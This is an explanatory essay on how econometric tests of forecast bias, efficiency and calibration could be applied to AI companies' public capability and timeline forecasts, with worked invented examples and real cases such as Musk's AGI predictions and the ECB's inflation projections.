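# Testing whether AI labs' own capability and timeline forecasts are systematically biased

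## What does it mean for a forecast to be biased?

Forecast bias is a forecaster's tendency to err in one direction over many forecasts. Economists have looked for it for decades in official predictions of growth, inflation and unemployment. Their tools also apply, with some difficulty, to lab forecasts, which are dated public statements by an AI company, or by someone speaking for it, about what AI will do and when. AI companies and their leaders make such forecasts often, and the companies have a stake in being believed because they sell AI, raise money on its future and lobby the governments that regulate it.

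In an interview on 8 April 2024 with Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", meaning 2025. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, reported that Musk had earlier given 2029 as the date for full artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most human mental work), and that he was seeking billions of dollars from investors for xAI at the time. When 2025 ended, jessicata graded a nearly identical Musk forecast "mostly false" in *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of such statements, while granting that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. At Davos in January 2026, Musk said that AI might pass any human by the end of that year, and would do so no later than 2027, according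 to NDTV's *Will have AI smarter than any human by year end* (2026).

So the forecast probably missed. That is some evidence of bias, but far from conclusive, partly because the deadline was loose. HeraldLIVE's *AI will be smarter than smartest human next year, says Tesla's Musk* (2024) quotes him as saying "probably next year, within two years" in the same interview. The larger difficulty is the word "probably". Suppose a careful forecaster uses it for events that happen 70% of the time, and a forecaster who leans too early uses it for events that happen 35% of the time. The careful one still misses 30% of the time, and the other misses 65% of the time. A reader who starts at even odds on which of the two is speaking should, after one miss, put about 68% on the one who leans early.

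One hit shifts the reader's estimate about as much in the other direction. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026, in words reprinted by Ammon News (2026). *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had one. In the toy example above, a hit takes the reader from even odds down to one in three. This hit deserves less weight because OpenAI set the goal, worked towards it and then announced its own success.

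### Errors, signs and directions

A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, on the same scale. If a lab predicts that the best model will score 80 on a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) and the best model scores 65, the error is −15 points. *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts* (Mincer and Zarnowitz, 1969) uses this order, but some published records reverse it, so anyone comparing records has to check the order first. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes economic forecasts for the US Congress, subtracts the outcome from the forecast. In January 2017 it projected average growth of 2.2% for the next two years, and growth averaged 2.6%. CBO (2023) records this as an error of −0.4 percentage points, which is +0.4 under the convention used here.

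The sign of an error can also be misleading when the forecast is a date. If a lab predicts a milestone for 2026 and it arrives in 2029, the error is +3 years. The error is negative for the forecast of 80 that turned out to be 65, yet in both cases the lab expected more progress than occurred. For a measure where lower is better, such as a rate of mistakes, expecting too much progress also gives a positive error. Naming the direction is easier. A forecast is too fast if the forecaster expected more progress, or an earlier date, than occurred, and too slow in the opposite case.

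"Optimistic" and "pessimistic" are poor words for the direction of bias in AI forecasts, because a person can expect advanced AI soon and dread it. Musk signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month halt to advanced AI development, and a year later he predicted superhuman AI within two years. The words work tolerably well in economics, where nearly everyone wants high growth and low unemployment. Even there, "optimistic" can describe a forecast that was too low. Belongia, in a 1988 study for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, calls White House advisers "overly optimistic about future inflation" because they predicted less inflation than occurred.

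Bias is an average error that differs from zero over many forecasts. Errors of −4, −6 and −5 points average −5, which means the forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. Mincer and Zarnowitz point out that even an unbiased forecaster's errors will, by luck, have a nonzero average in a limited sample, which is why economists run regression tests instead of just looking at the mean.

Forecasts are efficient if nobody could have predicted their errors from information the forecaster had at the time. Suppose a lab's score forecasts are 5 points too high when it has just released a model and 5 points too low the rest of the time, in equal numbers. The average error is zero, so the forecasts are unbiased, but anyone who knew the release dates could improve every one. Mincer and Zarnowitz use a narrower version that considers only the information in the forecast itself. By their definition,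 a forecaster who guesses too low when values are high and too high when they are low is inefficient. Under the broad version, forecasters must make the best use of everything relevant, which CBO concedes is harder to assess.

Many AI forecasts are stated as probabilities, and the corresponding concept for these is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of ten events a 70% probability and seven happen, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated at 70%.

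The horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it refers to. Musk's was just under 21 months. A six-month miss is proportionally larger on a forecast for next year than on one for next decade, so the two don't belong in one average. CBO separates its two-year and five-year forecasts for a similar reason. Its five-year forecasts were less accurate than its two-year forecasts for interest rates and unemployment, but at least as accurate for the other variables it checked.

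### Wrong, inaccurate, biased, insincere

People who say the labs' forecasts "can't be trusted" may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

A single wrong forecast is weak evidence of bias. The White House Council of Economic Advisers projected growth of roughly 4% a year for 2025 through 2028, but actual growth was around 2.5% in fiscal 2025 and 2.2% in fiscal 2026. *Trump CEA Projections Tracker* (2026), from the Washington budget watchdog CRFB, records the gap but cautions that it does not necessarily reflect on the quality of the projection, because other laws and economic changes also affected growth. Both years also come from the same projection, so they are closer to one miss than to two.

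Forecasts are biased when their errors tend to go in one direction. Inaccuracy is the size of the errors, regardless of direction, and is usually measured by the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. Two invented forecasters, Ada and Ben, show how much bias and inaccuracy can differ. Each year for four years, both predict the year's top score on the same benchmark.

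| Year | Outcome | Ada's forecast | Ada's error | Ben's forecast | Ben's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 70 | −30 | 43 | −3 |
| 2 | 50 | 30 | +20 | 52 | −2 |
| 3 | 60 | 30 | +30 | 63 | −3 |
| 4 | 70 | 90 | −20 | 72 | −2 |
| Average error | | | 0 | | −2.5 |
| Root mean square error | | | 25.5 | | 2.5 |

Ada shows no bias at all and is nearly useless. Ben is too fast every single year and anyone would rather have his numbers. Mincer and Zarnowitz give the identity behind this:

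mean square error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

For Ada that is 650 = 0 + 650, and for Ben it is 6.5 = 6.25 + 0.25. Almost all of Ben's error is a constant bias, which a reader can remove by subtracting 2.5 points from his forecasts. Ada's forecasts have no such bias, but they are inefficient, because her high forecasts were too high and her low ones too low, so moving them all towards the middle would have helped. CBO worries about offsetting errors in its own record, noting that a small average error can come from large overestimates and underestimates that mostly cancel.

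An unbiased forecaster can still be less accurate than others. By the 1980s, critics were accusing the White House's Council of Economic Advisers of "cooking" its numbers. Belongia tested the Council's and the Congressional Budget Office's (CBO) forecasts for 1976 to 1987 and found no significant bias in either. But three private forecasters, also unbiased, were generally more accurate than CBO, and one of them was more accurate than the Council.

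A forecast is insincere if the forecaster privately expects something else, which is a separate question from whether it is biased. A company full of people who joined because they thought AGI was close could sincerely publish forecasts that are much too early. An executive could also adjust a date to suit an audience and happen to be right. Errors alone therefore cannot show whether a forecast was sincere. That takes evidence of private belief, such as an internal plan that assumes a different date.

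The Musk case shows how easily claims of error, bias and insincerity are confused. Morris writes that Musk's forecasts are often premature, especially about products he is trying to sell, and lists self-driving Teslas, a Mars flight once due by 2024, and a Cybertruck that came more than two years late. This list is better evidence of bias than a single miss would be, though a journalist looking for late promises will find some. It does not by itself show that he is insincere. Musk brought forward his date for human-level AI while raising money, which looks suspicious, but he also said that the chip shortage was easing, which would be an honest reason to change the date.

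### Whose forecasts

Three groups make most of the forecasts worth testing. The first is AI developers, meaning the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and the executives and staff who speak for them. They know things that outsiders don't, and they have the most to gain from being believed. Their forecasts are often vague enough that people later disagree about whether they came true. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would soon write 90% of code, but Redwood Research doubted in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) that this had come true even at Anthropic.

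In expert panels and surveys, researchers and other specialists answer set questions. The best-known survey, led by Katja Grace, covers people who publish AI research. A newer one is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs and whose first results came out in November 2025.

Prediction platforms combine the forecasts of anyone who wants to take part. Metaculus pools stated probabilities, while prediction markets let people trade on the outcome. Both have written rules for deciding the result, which many lab forecasts lack.

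The three groups' headline numbers are hard to compare because they come from different questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that some leaders of frontier labs expect AGI within one to four years, that prediction markets put it in the 2030s, and that the most recent large expert survey has a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. In that survey, the same pool of experts gave a median of 2116 for the full automation of labour, 69 years later, so a difference in the question can outweigh any difference between the groups. A fair comparison needs questions with the same wording, forecast date and rule for deciding the outcome.

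### Who relies on the labs, and what a correction would change

Sarma and colleagues name government officials, investors and the labs' own leaders among those who have to plan around the arrival of advanced AI. In May 2025, for example, Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, told a conference that officials had once thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050 but now expected it in 2026, and that the next EU budget must therefore be able to respond fast (quoted in the LessWrong post *President of European Commission expects human-level AI*). The Irish Council for Civil Liberties said she had relied on profit-motivated remarks by Amodei, Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to The National (2025). More than 70 scientists asked her to retract her claim, as RTÉ reported in *Scientists call on EU Commission President to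 withdraw AI comment*. In *AI hype is steering EU policy off course*, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) later counted over 200 signatures and argued that the same speculation had entered the Commission's AI plans.

The critics had a fair complaint about sourcing, but they were writing in 2025 about a prediction for 2026, so they could not yet measure its error. They argued from motive, which is a good reason to check for bias but does not show how large the bias is.

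Planners need to know the size of the bias so they can correct for it. Mincer and Zarnowitz describe the simplest correction, which is to shift each new forecast by the average past error. If the labs' forecast dates had been two years too early on average, "one to four years" would become three to six. Those two extra years could give a government time to hire people who can test the systems, instead of having to improvise. Sarma and colleagues say that on the labs' own dates, much of the preparation they recommend would need to be radically compressed, or events might overtake it. An investor would apply the same shift to the year in which revenue is expected.

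The correction could also go the other way. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), an outside forecaster scores predictions made that January and reports that one, about the length of software task AI can complete half the time, already looked clearly too cautious by early March. If the labs' forecasts also tended to be too cautious, planners would have less time than the labs say.

Correcting a forecast for past bias works only while the world and the forecaster's method stay roughly as they were. Mincer and Zarnowitz state this condition, and CBO finds it awkward even for its own forecasts because its methods keep changing. If the forecasts had no bias to begin with, a two-year correction makes the planner two years late.

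## How do economists test forecasts for bias and efficiency?

A planner needs to know whether a lab's average past error reflects bias or chance before using it to adjust the lab's forecast dates. Economists check this with regressions, which fit a line to past forecasts and outcomes. Their null hypothesis is that the forecaster doesn't have the flaw they are testing for, and they calculate how often such a forecaster would produce a record at least this bad by chance. They usually reject the null if that probability is below 5%, so about one in twenty forecasters without the flaw will still fail the test.

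### Is the average error zero?

The simplest test regresses the forecast error on a constant and nothing else:

error = α + noise

The null hypothesis is α = 0. The best estimate of α is the average error, so economists test the hypothesis by dividing the average error by its standard error, which measures how much the average would vary by chance. The result is a t-statistic. Economists often trace the test to Holden and Peel's *On Testing for Unbiasedness and Efficiency of Forecasts* (1990).

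Ben, the invented forecaster who was too fast every year, has an average error of −2.5 with a standard error of 0.29, which gives a t-statistic of −8.7. With four errors, any t-statistic beyond 3.2 in either direction is significant at the 5% level, so even this short record is enough to show that his forecasts are biased. Ada's errors average exactly zero, so she passes the test.

Rejecting the null hypothesis of no bias means that the forecasts were too high or too low on average over the period, by more than chance would easily explain. It doesn't mean that the forecaster was careless or insincere, and a forecaster who is hurt more by errors in one direction may deliberately skew forecasts in the other. Failing to reject the null doesn't mean that there is no bias, especially when the record is short or the errors are large.

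In a longer invented record, a lab forecasts each January for eight years how many points the best score on a benchmark will gain by December.

| Year | Forecast gain | Actual gain | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | +2 |
| 2 | 16 | 10 | −6 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| 4 | 12 | 10 | −2 |
| 5 | 18 | 15 | −3 |
| 6 | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| 7 | 4 | 8 | +4 |
| 8 | 14 | 13 | −1 |
| Average | 11 | 10 | −1 |

The average error is −1, so the lab forecast slightly faster progress than occurred. The errors have a standard deviation of 3.02, which divided by the square root of eight gives a standard error of 1.07. The t-statistic is therefore −0.94, well short of the 2.36 needed for significance with eight errors. The lab has no detectable bias on this test, but its forecasts have another fault that the average doesn't show.

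### Do outcomes move one for one with forecasts?

Mincer and Zarnowitz regress the outcome on the forecast:

outcome = a + b × forecast + noise

The joint null hypothesis is that a = 0 and b = 1. If it holds, the outcome is the forecast plus noise, and no straight-line adjustment would improve the forecasts.

We calculate b for the invented lab from two sums. The first multiplies each forecast's difference from the average forecast of 11 by the same year's difference between the outcome and the average outcome of 10, and the eight products add up to 84. The second adds up the squares of the forecasts' differences from 11, which gives 168. The slope b is 84/168 = 0.5, and the intercept a is 10 − 0.5 × 11 = 4.5. When the lab's forecast was ten points higher, the outcome was only five points higher on average.

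The joint test compares two sums of squared misses. Taking the lab's forecasts at face value gives 72, and the fitted line gives 22. The fitted line always does at least as well, because the analyst chose a and b to suit the data, so the question is whether it does better by more than luck would allow:

F = [(72 − 22) / 2] / (22 / 6) = 6.8

The 2 is the number of restrictions in the null hypothesis, and the 6 is the eight observations minus the two fitted parameters. An efficient forecaster would produce an F this large about 3% of the time. The F exceeds the 5% threshold of 5.1, so the analyst rejects the null.

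The lab's errors differed with the size of its forecasts. It overestimated progress by 3 points on average in the four years when it forecast 12 points or more, and underestimated it by 1 point in the other four. These errors partly cancel, so the test on the average found little bias.

Mincer and Zarnowitz also split the variance term of their mean square error identity in two:

mean square error = (average error)² + (1 − b)² × variance of the forecasts + remainder

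For the lab, this is 9 = 1 + 5.25 + 2.75. Adding the average error to every forecast would only reduce the mean square error from 9 to 8. Replacing each forecast with 4.5 + 0.5 × forecast would reduce it to 2.75, and would turn a new forecast of 20 points into 14.5. The drop to 2.75 overstates the benefit, because the correction was fitted and tested on the same eight years.

Clements (2022), in *Forecaster efficiency, accuracy and disagreement*, avoids this problem by correcting each forecast using only information available to the forecaster at the time. He applied the method to the 50 most frequent respondents to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of forecasters of the US economy, from late 1990 to mid-2017. Some had been persistently more accurate than others. The evidence for such differences was much weaker after the correction, which suggests that the worse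 forecasters were partly misusing information they already had.

Mincer and Zarnowitz found a real case much like the invented lab. One of their sources forecast US business spending on plant and equipment for each year from 1953 to 1962. The forecasts averaged $32.0 billion and the outcomes $32.6 billion, so there was hardly any bias. But the slope was 0.605. The forecasts' excessive spread accounted for 44% of the mean square error, and the average error for 4%. Even so, the joint test rejected the null only at the looser 10% level. The slopes for the other eight series they tested were between 0.91 and 0.97.

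A rejection needs careful interpretation because the null combines two claims. Holden and Peel show that a = 0 and b = 1 together guarantee an unbiased forecast, but that a forecast can be unbiased without them. Ada's average error, for example, is zero even though her line has an intercept of about 49 and a slope of 0.11. An analyst who rejects the joint null and reports bias may have found only inefficiency, so Mincer and Zarnowitz follow a rejection with separate tests of the average error and the slope.

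Rejecting the null doesn't prove that the forecaster was irrational either. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, rejected it at the 5% level for 29 of 108 professional forecasters, but showed that rational forecasters could produce such results if guessing too high and guessing too low weren't equally bad for them. Errors in the data can also pull b below 1. If an analyst makes random errors when turning vague statements into numbers, the recorded forecasts will vary more than the real ones did, and outcomes will seem to follow them less closely.

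A forecaster who has only part of the relevant information can also pass by using that part well, as Clements explains. This makes the test convenient for outsiders, who rarely know what information a forecaster had beyond the forecast itself. A forecaster may also pass only because the record is too short to reveal bias. Belongia found no bias in the White House advisers' forecasts, but he had only 12 annual forecasts of each variable. With a longer series reaching back to 1962, partly reconstructed from qualitative statements, he did find bias in their inflation forecasts.

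### Can anyone see the next revision coming?

Forecasters often predict the same outcome several times as the date approaches. Suppose a lab predicts in January that the best score on a benchmark will be 60 at the end of the year, then raises its forecast to 66 in April, 70 in July and 73 in October. Its revisions are +6, +4 and +3. In July, a reader might have guessed from the first two revisions that the next would also be upward. The lab could have made the same guess, so it should have raised its July forecast further.

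Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, turned this idea into a test. Only news should change an efficient forecast, and nobody can predict the direction of news. The test regresses each revision on an earlier one:

revision = c + λ × earlier revision + noise

The null hypothesis is λ = 0. A positive λ means that forecasters move towards their eventual view gradually, and a negative λ means that they overshoot and then reverse. Three upward revisions in a row are only weak evidence of a positive λ, because good news can arrive three times in a row by chance, so the analyst needs many sequences of revisions. Nordhaus looked at forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and found positively correlated revisions in 50 of 51 tests.

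This test doesn't require knowing the outcome, which makes it appealing for AI forecasts whose dates are still years away. Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues (2014), in *Information Rigidities*, used it on growth forecasts for 36 countries because statistical offices keep revising their growth figures, and calculating errors would have meant choosing which figure to treat as the truth. They compared each three-month forecast revision with the one from the three months before. The two periods must not overlap, because the same news would then enter both revisions and make them look correlated. For average forecasts made close to the end of the year, λ was 0.37 in advanced economies and 0.41 in emerging ones.

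A forecaster can pass the Nordhaus test and still be badly biased. A lab whose forecasts were always 20 points too high would pass if it revised them only in response to new information. A forecaster who fails the test may have understood the news fully at once but revised gradually to avoid having to reverse course later.

### Under-reaction and over-reaction

Once outcomes are available, an analyst can check whether forecasters moved too little or too far. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, regress the error on the latest revision:

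outcome − forecast = c + β × revision + noise

The null hypothesis is that c and β are both zero. If β is positive, outcomes tend to move past the new forecast in the direction of the revision, which means the forecasters under-reacted. If β is negative, they over-reacted. For the average inflation forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1969 to 2010, Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimate β at 1.23, with a standard error of 0.50. So when the average forecast rose by one percentage point, inflation tended to be 1.23 points above the new forecast.

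This number also measures how slowly the average forecast moves. Suppose the old forecast was 60, the best estimate given today's information is 70, and forecasters cover only 45% of the distance. The new forecast is 64.5, so the revision is 4.5 and the expected remaining error is 5.5, about 1.2 times the revision. The weight left on the old forecast is β/(1 + β), which is 0.55 when β is 1.23. Coibion and Gorodnichenko suggest that forecasters may update only every six or seven months on average, or may update all the time but discount new data because it is noisy.

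The regression also limits the analyst's freedom to search for a variable that gives the desired result. A general efficiency test regresses errors on anything the forecaster could have known, and an analyst who tries enough variables will eventually find one that seems to matter. Coibion and Gorodnichenko, for example, chose past inflation, interest rates, oil prices and unemployment because earlier work had flagged them, and each one predicted errors in the inflation forecasts. When they added the forecast revision to the regression, only unemployment still predicted the errors.

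A positive β can have more than one explanation. Coibion and Gorodnichenko derive the same equation for a forecaster who knows the best estimate but whose reputation suffers when they change a published number. They doubt that this explains their results, because they find similar patterns among academics, banks, other businesses and consumers, not all of whom have clients to impress, and in expectations inferred from financial markets.

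The interpretation of β also depends on whether the forecast is one person's or an average. If several forecasters each see a different clue and respond sensibly to it, the average moves too little because nobody has responded to everyone else's clues. β for the average is then positive even though no individual made a mistake. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, find that individual professional forecasters typically over-react while their average under-reacts. Fuhrer, who also studied individual survey responses, found that individuals under-react, and economists haven't settled the disagreement. Many lab forecasts come from a single executive. Averaging couldn't explain a positive β in one executive's record, and results for panel averages are a poor guide to what to expect from it.

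### When forecasts overlap

The usual standard errors are calculated as if each forecast error were independent of the others, which often isn't true. Suppose a lab publishes a three-year forecast every January. Its forecasts from 2021, 2022 and 2023 all cover the year 2023, so an unexpected breakthrough that year pushes all three errors in the same direction. The problem arises whenever the horizon is longer than the gap between forecasts, even if the forecaster is perfectly efficient. *Uncovering Bias in Uncovered Interest Parity Tests* (2024), on exchange-rate forecasts, credits the point to a 1980 paper by Hansen and Hodrick.

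The effect can be large. Suppose every year brings one independent surprise with a variance of 1, and the error on a three-year forecast is the sum of three such surprises. An analyst who has ten of these forecasts, one made each year, and treats them as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.55 for the average error, when the correct figure is 0.91. The analyst would then find bias in an unbiased forecaster about 24% of the time, instead of 5%. The ten forecasts carry less information about bias than four independent ones would. Keeping only the first, fourth, seventh and tenth, whose errors are independent, would give a slightly better standard error of 0.87.

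The usual remedy is robust standard errors, which change the uncertainty around the estimated bias but not the estimate itself. The most common version comes from *A Simple, Positive Semi-Definite, Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Consistent Covariance Matrix* (Newey and West, 1986). This method measures how errors one period apart, two periods apart, and so on move together, then adds these amounts to the variance with weights that shrink as the gap grows. In the example above, weights of two-thirds and one-third would raise the standard error from 0.55 to 0.80, most of the way to 0.91.

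That calculation assumes the analyst knows the true correlations. In practice the analyst has to estimate them from the same few errors, and the resulting tests can be unreliable even with a lot of data. Lazarus, Lewis and colleagues (2018), in *HAR Inference*, simulated tests with 200 observations in which the null hypothesis was true. At a nominal 5% level, the textbook Newey-West method rejected it 11.4% of the time when the data were moderately correlated over time and 18% of the time when they were strongly correlated. They recommend including correlations over 19 periods instead of 5 for a sample of this size and using stricter thresholds for rejection, which lowered the false rejection rates to 7.9% and 10.8%. A set of lab forecasts is likely to be far smaller than 200, so analysts can't rely on robust standard errors to correct for correlated errors.

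### The European Central Bank's inflation projections

Granziera, Jalasjoki and Paloviita (2021), in *The Bias and Efficiency of the ECB Inflation Projections*, apply most of these tools to the European Central Bank (ECB), which has an interest in its forecasts being believed. The ECB tries to keep euro-area inflation near a target, and people who expect inflation to be near the target set prices and wages in ways that help keep it there. A forecast that inflation will soon return to target could therefore be useful to the bank even if it is a little wrong.

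Granziera and colleagues tested confidential quarterly projections that the ECB made between the end of 1999 and the end of 2019, for horizons from the current quarter to eight quarters ahead. There are 81 projections at the shortest horizon and 73 at the longest. They first ran the Holden-Peel test at each horizon, with Newey-West standard errors because the projections overlap. The average error was never more than 0.14 percentage points and never significantly different from zero. They then regressed errors on revisions and again found nothing significant, so on these tests the projections were unbiased and efficient.

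But opposite errors in different circumstances could have cancelled out, as they did for the invented lab. To check, Granziera and colleagues added a variable for the state of inflation when the ECB made each projection:

error = α₀ + α₁ × d + noise

Here d is 1 if inflation was below target when the projection was made, and 0 otherwise. The null hypothesis is that α₀ and α₁ are both zero. The average error is α₀ for projections made with inflation at or above target, and α₀ + α₁ for those made with inflation below it. The ECB's stated aim was inflation "below, but close to, 2%", which Granziera and colleagues took to mean 1.8%, following earlier estimates. They calculated d from the inflation figures the staff would have had at the time. Using later figures would have grouped the projections by information the forecasters didn't have.

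| Quarters ahead | Average error, all projections | Inflation at or above 1.8% when forecasting | Inflation below 1.8% when forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.03 | +0.09 | −0.02 |
| 2 | +0.07 | +0.19 | −0.06 |
| 3 | +0.11 | +0.32 | −0.06 |
| 4 | +0.13 | +0.37 | −0.07 |
| 5 | +0.14 | +0.35 | −0.03 |
| 8 | +0.02 | +0.14 | −0.02 |

When inflation was high, the ECB expected it to fall back faster than it did, and its projections for a year ahead were too low by an average of 0.37 percentage points. When inflation was low, the projections were too high by an average of only 0.06 or 0.07 points. Granziera and colleagues describe this as a bias towards the target, but nearly all of it comes from the high-inflation periods. The test of α₁ shows only whether the average errors in the two states differ, not whether the low-inflation error differs from zero.

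They also let the response to revisions depend on whether inflation was above or below target. For forecasts three quarters ahead, β was 0.56 when inflation was above target, which is significant only at the 10% level. Taken at face value, this means that the staff gave new information about 64% of the weight it deserved. The figure was 77% when inflation was below target.

The ECB's projections take future oil prices, interest rates and exchange rates as given, so errors in those assumptions might explain the mistakes in the projections. Granziera and colleagues added the errors in each assumption to the regression. The direction of the pattern did not change, but once they accounted for oil price errors, both coefficients were significant only at three quarters ahead.

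The result is suggestive, and I would not call it secure.

The difference between the two states is significant only at the 10% level, even at the horizons where it is largest, and Newey-West standard errors tend to overstate the significance of such results. The results also depend on the choice of 1.8% as the target. They are stronger with a target of 1.7%, but with 1.9% the coefficients keep their signs and lose their significance. Granziera and colleagues think the pattern is consistent with an attempt to steer expectations, but they don't claim to have shown that this is the cause. Staff who overestimated the bank's power to bring inflation back to target would make the same errors.

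The same method would work on lab forecasts. For example, d could mark the months in which a company was raising money. The analyst would have to choose the variable before looking at the errors, because some of the many ways to split a record in two will show a difference by luck.

### Testing probabilities

When a forecast is a probability, the error is 1 minus the probability if the event happens, and 0 minus the probability if it doesn't. An analyst can average these errors as before, but a calibration regression gives more detail. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), because a straight line fitted to raw probabilities can run below 0% or above 100%:

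log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the stated probability

The null hypothesis is again a = 0 and b = 1. Each event's outcome is a yes or a no, not a log-odds value, so the analyst fits the line by logistic regression, which finds the a and b that make the observed outcomes most likely.

The two coefficients measure different kinds of error. If a = 0 and b = 0.5, events that the speaker puts at 80% happen 67% of the time and events at 20% happen 33% of the time, so the speaker is overconfident in both directions. If b = 1 and a = −0.69, the actual odds of every event are half the stated odds. Events at 80% again happen 67% of the time, but events at 20% happen only 11% of the time. This speaker's probabilities are all too high, and if every event is an advance in AI, the speaker expects progress too soon. The analyst first has to word all the events in the same direction, so that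 a 20% chance that AI will *not* pass some exam by 2027 becomes an 80% chance that it will.

Rejecting the null means that the forecaster was miscalibrated, but as with the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression, it doesn't show why. A calibrated forecaster may still know very little. For example, someone who uses each event's long-run average frequency as its probability is calibrated. Tsyplakov (2014), in *Theoretical guidelines for a partially informed forecast examiner*, argues that calibration is nonetheless the right standard when the examiner has only part of the information the forecaster used, as outsiders judging a lab usually do.

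The regression needs forecasts at a range of probabilities. If a speaker says 80% every time, the data can't separate the two faults above, since both turn 80% into 67%. A binomial check still works. Suppose a speaker gives ten independent events an 80% chance each, and four happen. The chance of exactly four, if the speaker is calibrated, is

210 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2⁶ ≈ 0.55%

where 210 is the number of ways to pick four events out of ten. Adding the chances of three, two, one and none brings the total to 0.64%. A calibrated speaker would do this badly about once in 157 such sets of forecasts.

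The probability that the speaker is calibrated depends on both this figure and how plausible the alternatives are. If the speaker's "80%" events really happen half the time, there is about a 38% chance of four or fewer happening, so the record fits that explanation far better than it fits calibration.

The calculation also relies on the ten events being independent. If they come in five pairs that succeed or fail together, four hits out of ten are equivalent to two out of five. A calibrated speaker would do that badly 5.8% of the time, so an analyst using the 5% threshold would no longer reject the null. Lab forecasts can easily be linked like this, because one delayed model can make several predictions fail at once.

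## When is a biased forecast a rational one?

The standard tests for bias and efficiency assume that a forecast five points too high is exactly as bad for the forecaster as one five points too low. Economists represent how bad each possible error is with a loss function. The usual choice is squared error, which is 25 for both +5 and −5. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of the outcomes the forecaster thinks possible, weighted by their probabilities, so analysts expect a rational forecaster's errors to average zero.

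Many forecasters face losses very different from these. *Estimating Loss Function Parameters* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2002) gives the example of a firm predicting demand for its product. If the firm guesses too low, it loses sales, customers and reputation. If it guesses too high, it pays for production and storage it didn't need. These losses need not be equal, and if they aren't, the firm should bias its forecast towards the less harmful error.

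### The best forecast when one error costs more

Suppose a lab is forecasting the best score on a benchmark next December. Each point of under-forecasting costs it 3 units, and each point of over-forecasting costs it 1. Take any candidate forecast and raise it slightly. If the outcome is above the forecast, the lab saves 3 units for every point it moved. If the outcome is below, it pays 1 more unit per point. Raising the forecast is therefore worthwhile as long as

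3 × P(outcome above forecast) > 1 × P(outcome below forecast)

The two sides are equal when the outcome has a 75% chance of falling below the forecast. So the lab's best forecast is the 75th percentile of its beliefs, a number that it expects to be too high three times in four. More generally, the best forecast is the percentile given by

α = cost of under-forecasting / (cost of under-forecasting + cost of over-forecasting)

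which is 3/4 here. Equal costs give α = 0.5, the median.

If the lab's beliefs follow a bell curve with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, the 75th percentile it publishes is 76.7. Even if those beliefs are exactly right, outcomes will average 6.7 below its forecasts in the long run, and with enough data the lab will fail any ordinary test for bias. The bias also grows with uncertainty. With a standard deviation of 20, the lab would publish 83.5. A rational bias of this kind should therefore usually be larger at longer horizons, where uncertainty tends to be greater.

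Most applied studies square the forecast error and weight it differently depending on whether the forecast was too high or too low. The same logic applies, but the best forecast is no longer a simple percentile. In the first example, a 3:1 weighting would make the best forecast 74.4.

### Working back from errors to costs

An outsider sees the forecasts and the outcomes but not the costs. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann turn the problem around by assuming that the forecaster chose well and asking which α would make the observed errors the result of good choices. With straight-line costs, the simplest estimate of α is the share of forecasts that were too high. With squared costs, it is

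α = total size of the over-forecasts / total size of all the errors

The invented lab forecast a benchmark's yearly gain for eight years. It over-forecast by 6, 1, 2, 3, 1 and 1 points, 14 in total, and under-forecast by 2 and 4 points, 6 in total. The estimate is therefore 14/(14 + 6) = 0.70. For these errors to be rational, the lab must weight a squared under-forecast about 2.3 times as heavily as a squared over-forecast.

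Almost any bias can look rational when judged by α alone, because some α will fit any average error. The test of efficiency is whether the same α holds whatever the forecaster knew at the time. In the four years when the lab forecast a gain of 12 points or more, every error was an over-forecast, so α is 1, as if the lab didn't mind over-forecasting at all. In the other four years α is 2/8 = 0.25, as if it minded over-forecasting more than under-forecasting. One fixed set of preferences can't easily explain both values, so the lab still looks inefficient even after we allow generously for them.

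Eight forecasts are too few for the formal version, the J-test. The test finds the single α that best fits all the chosen pieces of information together, then measures how poorly that α fits. A large J means no α in the assumed family reconciles the errors with efficient forecasting.

Elliott and colleagues applied this to the 108 US forecasters who had so often failed the ordinary test. Each had made at least 20 quarterly forecasts of nominal output growth, and 90 of them had forecast too low on average. When the researchers assumed that errors in either direction were equally bad, they rejected rationality at the 5% level for between 19 and 56 forecasters, depending on which information they used in the test. When they let α vary, rejections mostly fell to about the number expected by chance. For example, two of the sets of information gave seven and five rejections.

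The asymmetry needed to make the forecasts look rational was modest. Most estimates of α were between 0.3 and 0.5, and an α of 0.4 means that a squared over-forecast counts one and a half times as much as a squared under-forecast. An economist whose clients lose money when growth disappoints could plausibly weigh errors that way. But Elliott and colleagues warn that the test has little power with so few forecasts per person, so many of the forecasters who passed may still have been using information badly.

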